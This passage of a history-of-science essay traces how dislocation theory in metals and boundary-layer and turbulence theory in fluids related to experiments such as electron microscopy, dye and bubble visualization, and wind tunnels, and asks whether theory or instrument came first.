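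Other obstacles work similarly. Trapped carbon distorts the lattice of hardened steel, and the distortions impede dislocations. This explains the steel's hardness, which the X-ray photographs of martensite had left unexplained.

The theory also had to explain where all the dislocations came from. A dislocation that crosses a crystal disappears at the surface, so slip should use up the supply, yet metal contains more dislocations after it has been worked. Charles Frank in Bristol and Thornton Read at Bell Telephone Laboratories published a solution in 1950. As stress increases on a dislocation segment pinned at both ends, the segment bows out until it forms a semicircle, then expands without any further increase in stress. Its two sides swing round behind the pins, meet and cancel, leaving a closed loop that keeps spreading and a new segment between the pins that can repeat the process. By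 the estimate above, a segment 12 micrometres long in copper would start to multiply at about 1 megapascal, close to the measured strength.

### Evidence before the electron microscope

For years there was little direct evidence for the theory. Bragg made a model from up to 100,000 soap bubbles of equal size, floating in a regular raft. Dislocations appeared in the raft and visibly slid through it. Kelly, who was a research student in Bragg's laboratory, calls the bubbles the main experimental evidence that dislocations existed. The Cambridge teaching site DoITPoMS dates the experimental verification of dislocations to 1947, the year Bragg and John Nye published their fullest account of the raft. But the raft shows only that an orderly array of objects that attract one another can contain dislocations and deform through them, and is not evidence that a metal such as copper does.

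Crystal growth provided a much better test. By 1940, according to Condensed Concepts' *Topological defects determine the strength and growth rate of crystals* (2025), the accepted view was that a crystal grows by starting one new layer after another. W. K. Burton and Nicolás Cabrera calculated that in thin vapour new layers would start far too rarely to account for the growth of real crystals. Frank saw that a crystal with a screw dislocation doesn't need to start new layers. The dislocation leaves a step where it meets the surface, and atoms can attach to that step. Because the crystal is one continuous ramp, adding atoms never completes the layer. One end of the step is fixed at the dislocation, so the step must wind into a spiral as the rest of it advances.

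Frank published this in 1949, and in 1950 L. J. Griffin reported growth steps about one molecule high on the faces of beryl crystals. A. R. Verma and A. J. Forty found more, in the spiral shapes Frank had predicted. These observations strongly support the dislocation theory, because nobody had designed it to explain crystal growth. The spirals show only that dislocations reach the surface, not that they cause slip. However, Forty later used the same methods to observe the paths that single dislocations had taken through silver.

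Another test of the theory came from a fault in Bell Telephone's equipment. Fine whiskers, some only a thousandth of a millimetre thick, were growing on tin-plated parts and causing short circuits. Conyers Herring reasoned that a crystal this small might contain no dislocations. His colleague J. K. Galt bent some of the whiskers and found them about a thousand times stronger than ordinary tin.

J. M. Hedges and J. W. Mitchell then made dislocations visible inside a crystal. The French engineering school Mines Albi calls theirs the first observation and dates it to around 1950; they published in 1953. They used silver halides, the transparent, light-sensitive salts in photographic film. Exposure to light made specks of silver separate out along the dislocations, which then appeared as beaded lines under a light microscope. Crystallographers say the specks "decorate" the dislocation. The specks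 also tend to hold it in place, so the method is poor for watching dislocations move. It also did not work on most metals, because light does not pass through them.

By then specialists had largely accepted the theory. Read wrote in *Dislocations* in November 1953 that only a handful of theorists had once accepted it, but that the past five years had brought a "decisive break-through". He acknowledged that nobody had directly verified the source he and Frank had proposed, that people used it because it was simple and they could think of no alternative, and that the details of hardening remained obscure.

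### Three kinds of picture in 1956

Electron microscopes had existed since the 1930s, but metallurgists mostly used them on replicas, thin films that copy the shape of a surface. In *The Observation of Substructures in Crystals with the Electron Microscope*, Wilsdorf dates replica studies of dislocation boundaries to 1954. Seeing inside a metal requires sending electrons through it. At 50,000 to 100,000 volts, they pass only through foils roughly 100 to 5,000 ångströms thick. Robert Heidenreich at Bell had done this with thinned aluminium by 1949, but few people followed him.

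James Menter, near Cambridge, photographed a crystal lattice itself. He made the direct beam interfere with a diffracted one, which produced a line for each sheet of molecules. In some of the pictures, one line stopped partway, as the extra sheet does in the drawings of 1934. But his crystals were phthalocyanine, an organic compound whose sheets are 10 to 12 ångströms apart. The sheets in metals are only about 2 ångströms apart, too close for good commercial microscopes to resolve. *Electron-Microscope Observation of Dislocations in Metals* (Orlov, Usikov and Utevskii, 1962) gives the resolution of those microscopes as 8 to 10 ångströms.

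Overlapping two metal crystals partly avoids this limit. If their sheets have slightly different spacings d₁ and d₂, the overlap produces a coarser moiré pattern, like that of two layers of net curtain. The lines of this pattern are d₁d₂/(d₁ − d₂) apart. For palladium on gold, spacings of 1.38 and 1.44 ångströms give lines about 30 ångströms apart. A dislocation in either crystal appears in the pattern as a line that ends. Orlov and colleagues warn that such patterns often have more than one interpretation.

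Walter Bollmann in Geneva and Peter Hirsch, Robert Horne and Michael Whelan in Cambridge studied thin metal samples without trying to resolve the atoms. Bollmann thinned stainless steel by polishing it in an electrolytic bath. The Cambridge group reheated beaten aluminium foil to 350 degrees Celsius and then thinned it. Their 1956 paper, reprinted as *Direct Observations of the Arrangement and Motion of Dislocations in Aluminium* (2007), describes dark lines, mostly in the boundaries between small regions a micrometre or more across. Some lines moved while the group watched, quickly or in slow jerks, along the directions in which aluminium slips. That behaviour is hard to explain if the lines were scratches or dirt.

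Hirsch had come to the problem through X-rays. Bragg wanted to know the size of the fragments in heavily worked metal, and thought a very narrow X-ray beam would reveal them as separate spots. Hirsch helped build the equipment. Kelly, who took it over, also rolled gold thin enough to try electrons, and obtained one blurred micrograph and diffraction spots from crystals 0.1 to 0.3 micrometres across. He later remarked that if he had read Heidenreich, he would not have thinned the gold so crudely.

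### How a dislocation makes a dark line

The contrast in the foils comes from Bragg's law. The microscope's aperture blocks diffracted electrons, so any part of the foil that diffracts strongly looks dark. Electrons at 100,000 volts have a wavelength of 0.037 ångströms, and the most widely spaced sheets in aluminium reflect them at an angle of less than half a degree. Because this angle is so small, even slight bends in the sheets, such as those around a dislocation, can change the brightness a great deal.

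More exactly, if the defect displaces atoms by R, the wave they scatter shifts in phase by

α = 2πg·R,

where g is a vector perpendicular to the reflecting sheets, with a length of one divided by their spacing. If the atoms move only within those sheets, g·R is zero and the dislocation is invisible. Investigators use this to find the direction of slip, by tilting the foil until a line disappears. It also means that a region without lines may still contain dislocations.

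The lines are at least about 200 ångströms wide, some 70 times the distance between neighbouring atoms in aluminium. They show the strain around a dislocation rather than its centre, which may lie to one side of the line or between two parallel images of the dislocation. A perfect crystal can also produce dark lines where the foil bends or changes in thickness. According to Orlov and colleagues, tilting the foil slightly is usually enough to distinguish the two, because the false lines sweep across the picture, while a dislocation's line changes contrast, vanishes or jumps by about twice its width.

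### What the pictures added

The images came 22 years after the theory, and Read's article shows that experts did not need them to accept it. The images made the theory hard for anyone else to doubt and changed how people worked. At a Cambridge symposium on crystal defects in August 1960, half of the 80 experimental reports relied mainly on electron microscopy.

Some of what the microscope showed was new. A metal quenched from high temperature contains excess vacancies, places where an atom is missing. In 1957 nobody knew whether these vacancies drifted to existing dislocations or gathered into clusters. Hirsch recalled in 1987 that his group and another at Harwell quenched aluminium from about 600 degrees into iced brine, thinned it and found it full of dislocation loops 100 to 1,000 ångströms across. The vacancies had gathered into flat discs, which then collapsed to form the loops. The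 total area of the loops matched the expected number of vacancies, and there were no loops next to the grain boundaries, where vacancies could escape. The loops were of a different kind from the one Frank had described earlier, which cannot slide, and some of them slid.

The theory of hardening needed more correction. Taylor's 1934 theory had dislocations on one set of parallel planes, held up by obstacles that he assumed were already there. Fifty years later Orowan still complained that this was "no theory at all". In the 1950s many theorists instead supposed that dislocations pile up behind a barrier, so that their stresses add. In his 1953 thesis Kelly tested a formula of this type, (G/3)√(b/t), where t is the size of the fragments in heavily worked metal. It gave strengths of 79 megapascals for aluminium and 330 for iron, compared with measured values of 75 and 340. Bragg's formula gave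 only 15 and 74, though he had meant it as a lower limit.

Micrographs of worked aluminium and copper nevertheless showed few queues. Instead, dislocations formed tangled walls around cells that contained hardly any. X-ray work, including Kelly's, had already suggested this arrangement, but the micrographs showed it clearly, and later theories of hardening started from the tangles. So the formula had fitted well even though its mechanism was uncommon in these metals. The micrographs may undercount queues, however, because dislocations can slip out of a foil as it is thinned, and a queue is one of the arrangements most likely to break up.

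### Whether the theory really came first

Dislocation theory came first only in relation to the electron microscope, since measurements with older instruments had already revealed the problem. Tensile tests on single crystals provided a measured strength to compare with the strength Frenkel had calculated. Light microscopes had shown that metals slip along planes, and X-rays had shown what those planes were made of.

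Mechanical tests may have helped lead to the theory as well as raising the problem it solved. In Berlin, Orowan dropped his only zinc crystal, but straightened it, reheated it and stretched it anyway. It lengthened in sharp jerks instead of smoothly. He later said that this led him "almost unavoidably" to the dislocation, because the jerks suggested that slip starts in a few small places and spreads from them.

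"Unavoidably" seems too strong. Jerks, slip lines and low strength show that something concentrates the stress locally, but it could have been tiny cracks, which A. A. Griffith had used in 1920 to explain why glass is weak. Orowan's own experiments supported Griffith, since mica sheets were up to ten times stronger when he kept the load off their edges, where the cracks were. Fritz Zwicky proposed that crystals contain a built-in pattern of irregular regions. Orowan rejected this because he found faults in the calculations, rather than because of any observation.

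Orowan took about six years to go from the zinc crystal to a published theory, and he did much of the work while unemployed and living with his mother in Budapest. Taylor reached a similar picture without the jerks, though he too had spent years stretching metal crystals. Neither used an electron microscope, but probably neither would have arrived at the dislocation in 1934 without such stretching tests.

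## Making flow visible and the boundary layer

Air and water are transparent, so people can feel the drag of a stream but can't see how it flows around a body. For a long time the mathematics was little help. In 1768 Jean d'Alembert observed that the equations for a frictionless fluid give no drag on a body moving steadily through it. Heidelberger (2004) points out in *Models in Fluid Dynamics* that this contradicts the experience of anyone who has thrown a ball.

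This result, d'Alembert's paradox, follows from the way pressure depends on speed. Along the path of a steady, frictionless flow, p + ½ρv² stays constant, where p is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed. The fluid slows down in front of a sphere, speeds up around its sides and slows down again behind it, and the flow behind it mirrors the flow in front. The pressure behind therefore pushes the sphere forwards exactly as hard as the pressure in front pushes it back.

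The obvious omission was viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. By 1845 the Navier–Stokes equations included it, but physicists could solve them only for a few simple cases, such as slow flow in a very narrow tube. Beyond those cases, nobody could yet calculate the friction on a surface, because that required solving these equations (Anderson, 2005, *Ludwig Prandtl's Boundary Layer*). Engineers instead used rules of thumb and tests on models. The chemist Cyril Hinshelwood complained that hydraulic engineers observed things that nobody could explain, while mathematicians explained things that nobody could observe.

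### Coloured water in a glass tube

Osborne Reynolds, who also analysed the errors of the steam engine indicator, wanted to know why water sometimes flows in straight lines and sometimes in eddies. If U is a typical speed and L a typical length, such as the diameter of a pipe, then the inertia terms in the equations are of size U²/L. The friction terms are of size νU/L², where ν is the kinematic viscosity, meaning viscosity divided by density. Dividing the first by the second gives

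Re = UL/ν,

now known as the Reynolds number. Friction dominates when it is small, and inertia when it is large. Reynolds, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances* (1883), explains that he found this ratio in the equations before he did the experiment, and without solving them. He expected eddies to appear at some definite value of it, but the equations did not tell him what the value was or how the change would look.

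His main apparatus was a glass tube nearly five feet long and about an inch wide, lying in a tank of water. A trumpet-shaped wooden mouth let the water in smoothly. At the other end, an iron pipe ran down seven feet to a large tap, which controlled the speed of the flow. Another tube released a streak of coloured water in front of the mouth. Before the first run, on 22 February 1880, he let the water settle for four hours.

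At low speeds the colour formed a straight line along the whole tube. As Reynolds opened the tap, the line stayed steady until it suddenly mixed with the surrounding water at a point well down the tube and filled the rest of the tube with a coloured cloud. He saw by the light of an electric spark that the cloud consisted of distinct curls. He repeated the experiment with tubes about half an inch and a quarter of an inch wide, and with water between 4 and 22 degrees Celsius. The critical speed was inversely proportional to the diameter and proportional to the viscosity, as he had expected. His figures correspond to a Reynolds number of about 12,800.

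The suddenness surprised him, because he had expected the eddies to start feebly and grow with the speed. The critical speed also depended on how calm the water was before it entered the tube. Slow currents in a heated tank lowered it, and an open coil of wire in the tube made eddies appear at less than half the usual speed. He suspected that the flow could survive small disturbances but not larger ones. *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow* (2017) supports this explanation and reports that he observed critical Reynolds numbers from roughly 2,000 to 13,000, depending on how carefully he set up the pipe. *On The Critical Reynolds Number For Transition From Laminar To Turbulent* (2010) reports that later experimenters, who took even more care, kept the flow smooth up to 40,000 (Ekman in 1910) and 100,000 (Pfenniger in 1961). The number at which the dye breaks up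 therefore depends partly on the apparatus.

Reynolds thought there should also be a lower critical speed, below which existing eddies die out. Dye could not reveal it, because once mixed, dye stays mixed even if the water calms. So he sent deliberately disturbed water from the Manchester mains through lead pipes, gave it about ten feet to settle, and measured the loss of pressure over the next five. The loss was proportional to the speed at low speeds, but grew as the 1.72 power of the speed at higher ones. The change began at a Reynolds number of about 2,000, and in 1895 Reynolds put the value between 1,900 and 2,000.

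George Gabriel Stokes, who refereed Reynolds's 1883 paper for the Royal Society, called it valuable because it showed for the first time that the kind of motion depends on a relation between size and speed. The German engineer Gotthilf Hagen had seen both kinds of motion decades earlier by adding sawdust to water, but he didn't find that relation, so seeing the eddies was evidently not enough. Reynolds knew which quantities to vary because he had already found the ratio in the equations.

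Reynolds himself gave more credit to observation. Before the pipe experiments, he had injected dye behind a model propeller and watched vortex rings sink through a tank. According to the historian Olivier Darrigol, quoted in *Book Review: Worlds of Flow*, Reynolds concluded that neither imagination nor reason had revealed such motions, and that mathematics would be most useful once people could see what they were dealing with. His conclusion fits the sudden onset of eddies in the pipe, which he had not predicted, better than it fits the ratio.

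### A thin layer with a large effect

Air has a kinematic viscosity of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. If it flows at 30 metres a second along a plate one metre long, the Reynolds number is 2 million, so friction looks negligible. Yet a calculation that leaves friction out predicts zero drag. In 1904, at a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg, the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl explained how such seemingly negligible friction could still cause drag.

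Prandtl (1904), in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, assumed that fluid touching a wall sticks to it. The speed must therefore rise from zero at the wall to its full value some distance away. If this distance is very short, the speed changes steeply across it, and even a slightly viscous fluid exerts considerable friction. Prandtl called this region a transition layer or boundary layer. The old frictionless equations still work outside it.

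The thickness of the layer follows from comparing forces. Inertia along the plate is still of size U²/L, but friction is now of size νU/δ², because the speed changes over the distance δ instead of L. Inside the layer neither is negligible, so they must be about equal:

U²/L ≈ νU/δ²

δ ≈ √(νL/U).

For the plate this gives √(1.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 1/30), or about 0.7 millimetres. Prandtl's student Heinrich Blasius later solved the equations for the layer in detail. In his solution, the air reaches 99 percent of its full speed at about five times this distance from the plate, so the layer is about 3.5 millimetres thick at the plate's end. This holds only if the flow in the layer stays smooth. Eddies usually develop on a flat plate at Reynolds numbers between 350,000 and a million, which the flow here reaches well before the end of the plate, and they make the layer thicker.

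The same estimate gives the friction on the plate. The force per unit area is about ρνU/δ, which equals ρ√(νU³/L). Reducing the viscosity to a hundredth makes the layer ten times thinner and the friction ten times smaller, but some friction remains. Treating the thin layer separately from the flow outside it also made the mathematics much easier. The pressure hardly changes across the layer, so one can calculate it from the frictionless flow outside. One can then calculate the flow within the layer step by step, from the front of the body to the back.

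### Why flow leaves a wall

Surface friction accounts for only some of the drag on a sphere. The boundary layer has a larger effect when the flow separates, meaning that it leaves the surface and encloses a region of eddies behind the body. *Translation of Prandtl's original paper on the boundary layer* (2026), a full version of the lecture, gives Prandtl's explanation. Separation requires the pressure to rise in the direction of the flow, as it does behind the widest part of a sphere. Fluid outside the layer has enough kinetic energy to move into the higher pressure, but fluid near the wall has lost much of its energy to friction, so it stops and pushes outwards.

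If the pressure rises enough to slow the outer stream from U to 0.8U, the stream loses 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent of its kinetic energy. Fluid in the boundary layer is subject to the same pressure rise, but any of it moving at less than 0.6U starts with less than 36 percent of the stream's original kinetic energy. Unless faster fluid drags it along, it will stop before the pressure has risen by the full amount.

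Separation removes the mirror symmetry behind d'Alembert's paradox. The pressure behind the sphere no longer recovers fully, so it cannot balance the pressure in front. Prandtl argued that lowering the viscosity makes the separated layer thinner but leaves the flow pattern the same, so a fluid with almost no friction behaves quite differently from one with none. (Eddies inside the layer can delay separation, which is why a sphere's drag sometimes falls when its boundary layer becomes turbulent.)

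*Energy dissipation caused by boundary layer instability at vanishing viscosity* (2017) notes that Prandtl's theory breaks down at high enough Reynolds numbers in nearly every flow of practical interest. The solution to his equations also has a singularity at the point of separation, where it stops being smooth. According to *Boundary-layer separation beyond the square-root law* (2026), most rigorous results about this singularity are recent.

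### The duct, the channel and the photographs

Prandtl first encountered flow separation in a factory. According to *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (Eckert, 2017), Prandtl's employer asked him in 1901 to inspect a system that sucked shavings and dust away from workbenches. The system used too much power because the air left the walls and lost pressure where the tubes widened. Prandtl designed better joints, which the firm patented, but he recalled that he kept wondering why the air had left the walls until he found the answer in boundary layer theory three years later.

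He also built a water channel to study the question, a trough 1.5 metres long with a false floor so that water could flow above it and return underneath. According to the caption of a 1904 photograph of Prandtl beside the channel, he turned a paddle wheel by hand to drive the water. Guide vanes and four sieves calmed the flow before it reached the object being studied. Prandtl added fine, shiny flakes of a mineral, micaceous iron ore, to the water. The flakes line up where the water deforms, so they reflect light differently there.

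Prandtl showed twelve photographs from the channel with his lecture. In one series, water starts to flow past a cylinder, begins to separate, and forms two growing vortices, which give way to a wake that swings from side to side. The last two photographs show a cylinder with a narrow slot in one side, through which he sucked out a little water. This removed the boundary layer on that side, and the flow followed the surface as far as the slot.

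Prandtl's surviving working notes provide fairly good evidence on whether the photographs prompted the theory, tested it or only illustrated it. Bodenschatz and Eckert (2011) drew heavily on the notes in *Prandtl and the Göttingen School*, as Eckert did in his later account. The problem came from the duct. In a paper on steam nozzles published in 1904, before the lecture, Prandtl suggested that rising pressure might detach the flow, and he mentioned an unpublished study of his own. Eckert finds from the notes that Prandtl was mainly interested in how separation develops, and writes that the photographs "illustrated" the concept in 1904.

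Some philosophers argue that the channel mattered more than this, because seeing vortices form in it suggested dividing the fluid into two regions, and nothing in the existing theory did. Watching the water probably did help Prandtl, but physicists already had a related idea. Eckert notes that Stokes and William Thomson discussed thin "surfaces of discontinuity" in the nineteenth century. Prandtl compared his separated layers to the similar sheets in Hermann von Helmholtz's work. The photographs could not have given him the square-root law, because the flakes show where water deforms but not how fast it moves.

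The slotted cylinder tested the theory. If the boundary layer causes separation, removing the layer should prevent it, and it did. Heidelberger even calls the result proof that the layer exists and causes the separation. Only a tiny part of the water went into the slot, which counts against the objection that the suction simply pulled the stream towards the cylinder. Prandtl noticed that the flow now separated from the flat wall of the trough instead. He explained that the stream was following the cylinder into a widening passage, where it slowed and its pressure rose. Most of the photographs illustrated the theory, and two tested it. The channel may have helped Prandtl work the theory out, but he had the problem and part of the answer from elsewhere.

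### Order inside turbulence

The case that flow visualization came first is stronger for turbulence. For much of the twentieth century, researchers described turbulent flow mainly by averages, such as the mean speed at each distance from a wall, and these averages hid any pattern that kept moving.

In 1967 Stephen Kline and colleagues at Stanford published pictures of water flowing along a wall, made with hydrogen bubbles. They stretched a very fine wire across the flow and passed an electric current through the water, which split some of it and formed tiny bubbles along the wire. Pulsing the current released the bubbles in rows, and the bends in each row showed which parts of the water moved faster. Close to the wall, the bubbles gathered into long streaks of slow water with faster water between them, whereas most people had pictured this region as smooth or randomly disturbed. From time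 to time a slow streak lifted away from the wall, began to wobble and broke up.

The streaks were on average about 100ν/u* apart, where u* is √(τ/ρ), a speed that depends on τ, the friction force per unit area of wall. In water with a friction of 0.1 pascals, u* is 1 centimetre a second and the streaks are about a centimetre apart. The discovery came from an instrument rather than a theory, and it left theorists to explain the regular spacing. The streaks are not an artifact of the bubbles. In 1987 John Kim, Parviz Moin and Robert Moser computed a turbulent flow directly from the Navier–Stokes equations, with no wire or bubbles, and found streaks with about the same spacing.

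Garry Brown and Anatol Roshko, at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether differences in density explained why mixing layers spread slowly in supersonic flow. A mixing layer is the region where two streams of different speeds meet. They ran streams of gases such as helium and nitrogen side by side and took shadowgraphs, pictures that show changes in density because those changes bend light. Their 1974 paper showed a row of large, regular vortices like rollers, at Reynolds numbers where most researchers expected disorder. Researchers now call such lasting patterns coherent structures.

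The rollers had some precedent. Reynolds had made water and carbon bisulphide flow in opposite directions in one tube, and had seen regular waves on the surface between them curl into eddies. Prandtl had drawn a separated layer rolling up into distinct vortices. But it was surprising that something similar persisted in fully turbulent flow. A shadowgraph adds up the bending of light across the whole width of the flow, so it emphasises a roller that spans the width and blurs smaller irregular motions, which can make the flow look more orderly than it is.

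### How dye can mislead

A dye line joins all the fluid that has passed the point where the dye enters. In a steady flow the line also follows the direction of the current, but in an unsteady flow it may not, and people can then see waves or vortices that do not exist.

Imagine a stream that moves forwards at a speed U while all of it sways from side to side together, with sideways speed V cos ωt. At any instant every part of the water is moving in the same direction at the same speed. But dye at a distance x downstream left the nozzle at the earlier time t − x/U, and has since moved sideways by

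y = (V/ω)[sin ωt − sin(ωt − ωx/U)].

If water flows at 10 centimetres a second and sways from side to side once a second, reaching a sideways speed of 1 centimetre a second, the dye line has waves 10 centimetres long and about 3 millimetres from crest to trough, though there is no wave in the water. With an early, smaller apparatus, Reynolds found it extremely difficult to tell a wavering line of colour from genuine eddies when the water in the beaker was disturbed.

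Dye can seem to show vortices that are not there. In 1962 Francis Hama calculated how dye would move in a flow that carried a weak wave and whose speed varied from one side to the other. The dye lines steepened and rolled up as if vortices were growing, even though the wave's strength stayed constant.

Dye also spreads through water at least a thousand times more slowly than friction evens out differences in speed. A curl of colour can therefore remain long after the water has stopped turning. A new vortex in clear water, meanwhile, is invisible. Prandtl warned that the spirals in one of his drawings showed the lines that dye would make, not the direction of the flow. He also reported that streaks in the calm parts of some photographs came from water that had not been quite still when he started the wheel.

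The usual remedy is to measure velocity. In particle image velocimetry, which became common in the 1990s, a camera photographs small particles twice in quick succession, and a computer works out how far each group of particles moved. Researchers can then calculate how fast the fluid is turning at each point. For the swaying stream, they would find the same velocity everywhere and therefore no rotation.

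## Wind tunnels and the trustworthiness of small models

Pictures of a flow show where the air goes but not how hard it pushes, which a wind tunnel can measure. A fan drives air past a stationary model, and a balance, a set of levers or springs that holds the model, measures the force on it. This works because moving air pushes on a still body exactly as still air pushes on a moving one.

The French engineer Gustave Eiffel was well placed to check this. According to *Reflets de la physique* (2020), from 1903 he measured air resistance by letting plates and other shapes slide down a 115-metre cable on his tower, at up to 40 metres a second. In 1909 he opened a wind tunnel at the foot of the tower. *Building a Research Establishment*, a chapter in a history of American aerodynamics, credits him with confirming the principle by experiment.

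### The Wright brothers' balance

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright calculated the lift of a wing from the formula

L = kSV²c,

where S is the wing's area, V is the speed, and c is a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The number k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot facing a wind of one mile an hour. It bears the name of John Smeaton, the engineer who experimented on waterwheels, and the accepted value was 0.005. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had used that value to work out his tables of lift coefficients.

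According to NASA, the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift that Lilienthal's data predicted. Either the air pressure coefficient k or the lift coefficient c could be wrong, and the brothers could determine only the product of the two by flying the glider.

The brothers separated the two with a balance that set the lift of a small model wing against the drag of some flat plates in the same stream. If the plates have a total area A and the balance settles at an angle a, then

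kSV²c = kAV² sin a

c = (A/S) sin a.

NASA's *Lift Balance Operation* points out that k has dropped out of the calculation. The air speed has also dropped out, so the brothers did not need to know it exactly. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* describes a second balance that gave the ratio of lift to drag. Each balance had an extra pointer, not used for readings, so that the wind's pressure on the two pointers cancelled.

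The Wright brothers' wind tunnel was a wooden trough six feet long and sixteen inches wide, with a fan that blew air through it at 27 miles an hour. Starting around 22 November 1901, the brothers tested more than 150 wing shapes in about two weeks.

By NASA's account, the brothers got their value of Smeaton's coefficient, k, from flying kites and gliders, and only the lift coefficients from the tunnel. The tunnel's balance could not have measured k, because k cancels out of the balance's equation. But popular accounts often credit the tunnel with correcting k. For example, 1440's *Using wind tunnels, the brothers corrected a centuries-old error* attributes the better value of 0.0033 to tunnel data.

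Correcting both k and the lift coefficients mattered. Changing k from 0.005 to 0.0033 lowers the predicted lift by about a third, but the glider had produced two thirds less lift than predicted. With the right k and the old coefficients, the brothers would still have expected twice the lift they got.

The brothers used their new tables to design the successful glider of 1902. The tables recorded empirical regularities, which let them choose a good wing without knowing why it was good.

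### When two flows match

The Wrights' model wings were only a few inches long. To use the results on a glider, they had to assume that a wing's lift coefficient does not change with its size. Whether it does follows from the Navier–Stokes equations. For air moving well below the speed of sound,

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²v,

where v is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density and ν the kinematic viscosity. Now measure every length in units of the body's length L and every speed in units of the stream's speed U. Times are then in units of L/U, and pressures in units of ρU². The equation becomes

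∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²v.

Everything in it is now a pure number, and the size, speed, density and viscosity appear only through the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν. So if two bodies have the same shape and the same Reynolds number, the same equation governs the air around both, and one flow can be a scaled copy of the other. Engineers call this dynamic similarity. It lets them write any force on the body as

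F = ½ρU²S × C,

where the coefficient C depends on the shape and the Reynolds number but not separately on size or speed. The lift and drag coefficients in the rest of this section are values of C.

Two features of the derivation later caused problems. It assumes that the approaching air is equally smooth and the surfaces equally rough in both cases, and it does not rule out a body having more than one possible flow at the same Reynolds number.

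Take a wing with a chord, or front-to-back width, of 2 metres, flying at 50 metres a second. With ν at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres a second, its Reynolds number is

50 × 2/(1.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 6.7 million.

A one-twentieth model has a chord of 10 centimetres, so at the same speed its Reynolds number is only about 330,000. Blowing the air twenty times faster would restore the full-size Reynolds number, but 1,000 metres a second is about three times the speed of sound, and air at that speed compresses and forms shock waves. Compressing the air beforehand works better. At 20 atmospheres, air is twenty times as dense but has nearly the same viscosity. Since ν is viscosity divided by density, ν falls to a twentieth and the Reynolds number returns to 6.7 million at the original speed.

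### The tunnel in a boiler

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, ran into this problem with its first tunnel, which opened in 1920 at the Langley laboratory in Virginia. The tunnel was five feet across and took models of about one-twentieth scale. The Reynolds numbers were at best a tenth of those in flight. Margoulis (1921), in *A New Method of Testing in Wind Tunnels*, wrote that Reynolds numbers in flight were usually 15 to 25 times those in tunnels. Engineers had rules of thumb for scaling up the forces, but these proved unreliable when Langley compared models of a Curtiss Jenny biplane with the real aeroplane in flight.

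Wladimir Margoulis, who worked for the NACA in Paris, proposed filling a sealed tunnel with carbon dioxide, which is about one and a half times as dense as air. Max Munk, a former student of Prandtl's, proposed compressed air, which could be twenty times as dense as air at normal pressure, and the NACA hired him.

*The N. A. C. A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel*, by Jacobs and Abbott, describes the tunnel that Langley completed in March 1923. The whole tunnel sat inside a steel tank made of riveted plates, like a steam boiler. Compressors took about 70 minutes to fill the tank to 20 atmospheres. Two observers and a recorder worked from outside, reading the balance through small windows and adjusting it with electric motors. Air twenty times as dense pushes twenty times as hard at the same speed, so the models had to be strong. The standard wing was heat-treated duralumin, 30 inches long and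 5 inches wide, cut from a template accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

An experimenter could also change the density and keep everything else the same. In *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, Jacobs reports tests of six wing sections at 1 and 20 atmospheres, with Reynolds numbers of about 170,000 and 3.7 million. Using the same tunnel at both pressures removed many of the differences that complicate a comparison between a model and an aircraft. Langley later tested whole families of wing sections and published the results for designers.

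### Eiffel's sphere and Göttingen's sphere

Ten years earlier, two wind tunnels had produced different drag coefficients for spheres, with Göttingen's values twice as large as Eiffel's. In 1912 Otto Föppl, who worked with Prandtl at Göttingen, wrote that Eiffel's values contained obvious errors. According to Eckert, the Göttingen group supposed that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2 when processing his data.

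Eiffel repeated the tests at a range of speeds. At low speeds his coefficients agreed with Göttingen's. Above a critical speed, about 12 metres a second for a sphere 16.2 centimetres across, the coefficient suddenly fell by almost half. The Göttingen tunnel reached only about 10 metres a second, so nobody there had seen the drop.

The drop in C is large enough that the drag on the sphere falls as the speed rises. Drag is proportional to CU², so it decreases if C halves while the speed rises by less than 41 percent.

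The Göttingen group then increased the air speed in its own tunnel. Eckert says the group inserted a nozzle, while Reflets de la physique attributes the change to fan plans that Eiffel sent after Prandtl visited him in October 1913. With the faster air, Göttingen found the drop too.

Prandtl used his boundary-layer theory to explain why the sphere's drag falls above a critical speed. At low speeds the boundary layer is smooth and separates from the sphere near its widest part, about 90 degrees from the front. Above the critical speed the layer becomes turbulent. Its eddies mix in faster air from outside, so the air near the surface can move further into the rising pressure behind the sphere before separating, at about 130 degrees. This narrows the wake, the pressure behind the sphere recovers more, and the drag falls, a result that sounded paradoxical even to people who knew the theory.

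In 1914 Prandtl tested the explanation by fixing a thin wire around a sphere to make the boundary layer turbulent. If he was right, the wire would narrow the wake at a speed where the bare sphere still had a wide one, even though an added obstruction would normally be expected to increase drag. Smoke in the stream showed that the wake did narrow. This was a better test than another run at high speed because the wire, rather than a higher speed, changed the state of the layer.

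The sphere is therefore an instrument-first case, because the disagreement between the tunnels exposed the phenomenon. Someone who applied Bogen and Woodward's advice too quickly, and distrusted an effect that appeared in only one laboratory, would have dismissed it. But the disagreement was informative only because Eiffel varied the speed and found where the drop in drag began. Boundary layer theory was already eight years old, and without it the drop might have remained unexplained for much longer.

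Eiffel's critical speed corresponds to a Reynolds number of about 130,000, whereas later experiments put the drop in drag near 300,000. Rough surfaces and disturbances in the airstream both make the boundary layer turbulent at a lower Reynolds number, so the air in his tunnel was probably not very smooth. Researchers later used this effect to judge how turbulent a tunnel was, by finding the Reynolds number at which a sphere's drag fell in it.

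### Waves that noisy tunnels concealed

The sphere raised the question of why a smooth boundary layer becomes turbulent at all. Prandtl's group tried to answer it by calculation. They imagined a weak wave superimposed on the smooth flow along a plate, with a speed of the form

φ(y) exp[iα(x − ct)],

where x is the distance along the plate, y the height above it, and α is 2π divided by the wavelength. The equations allow only certain values of c, and these can be complex numbers. If the imaginary part of c is cᵢ, the wave's size changes as exp(αcᵢt). It dies away if cᵢ is negative and grows if cᵢ is positive.

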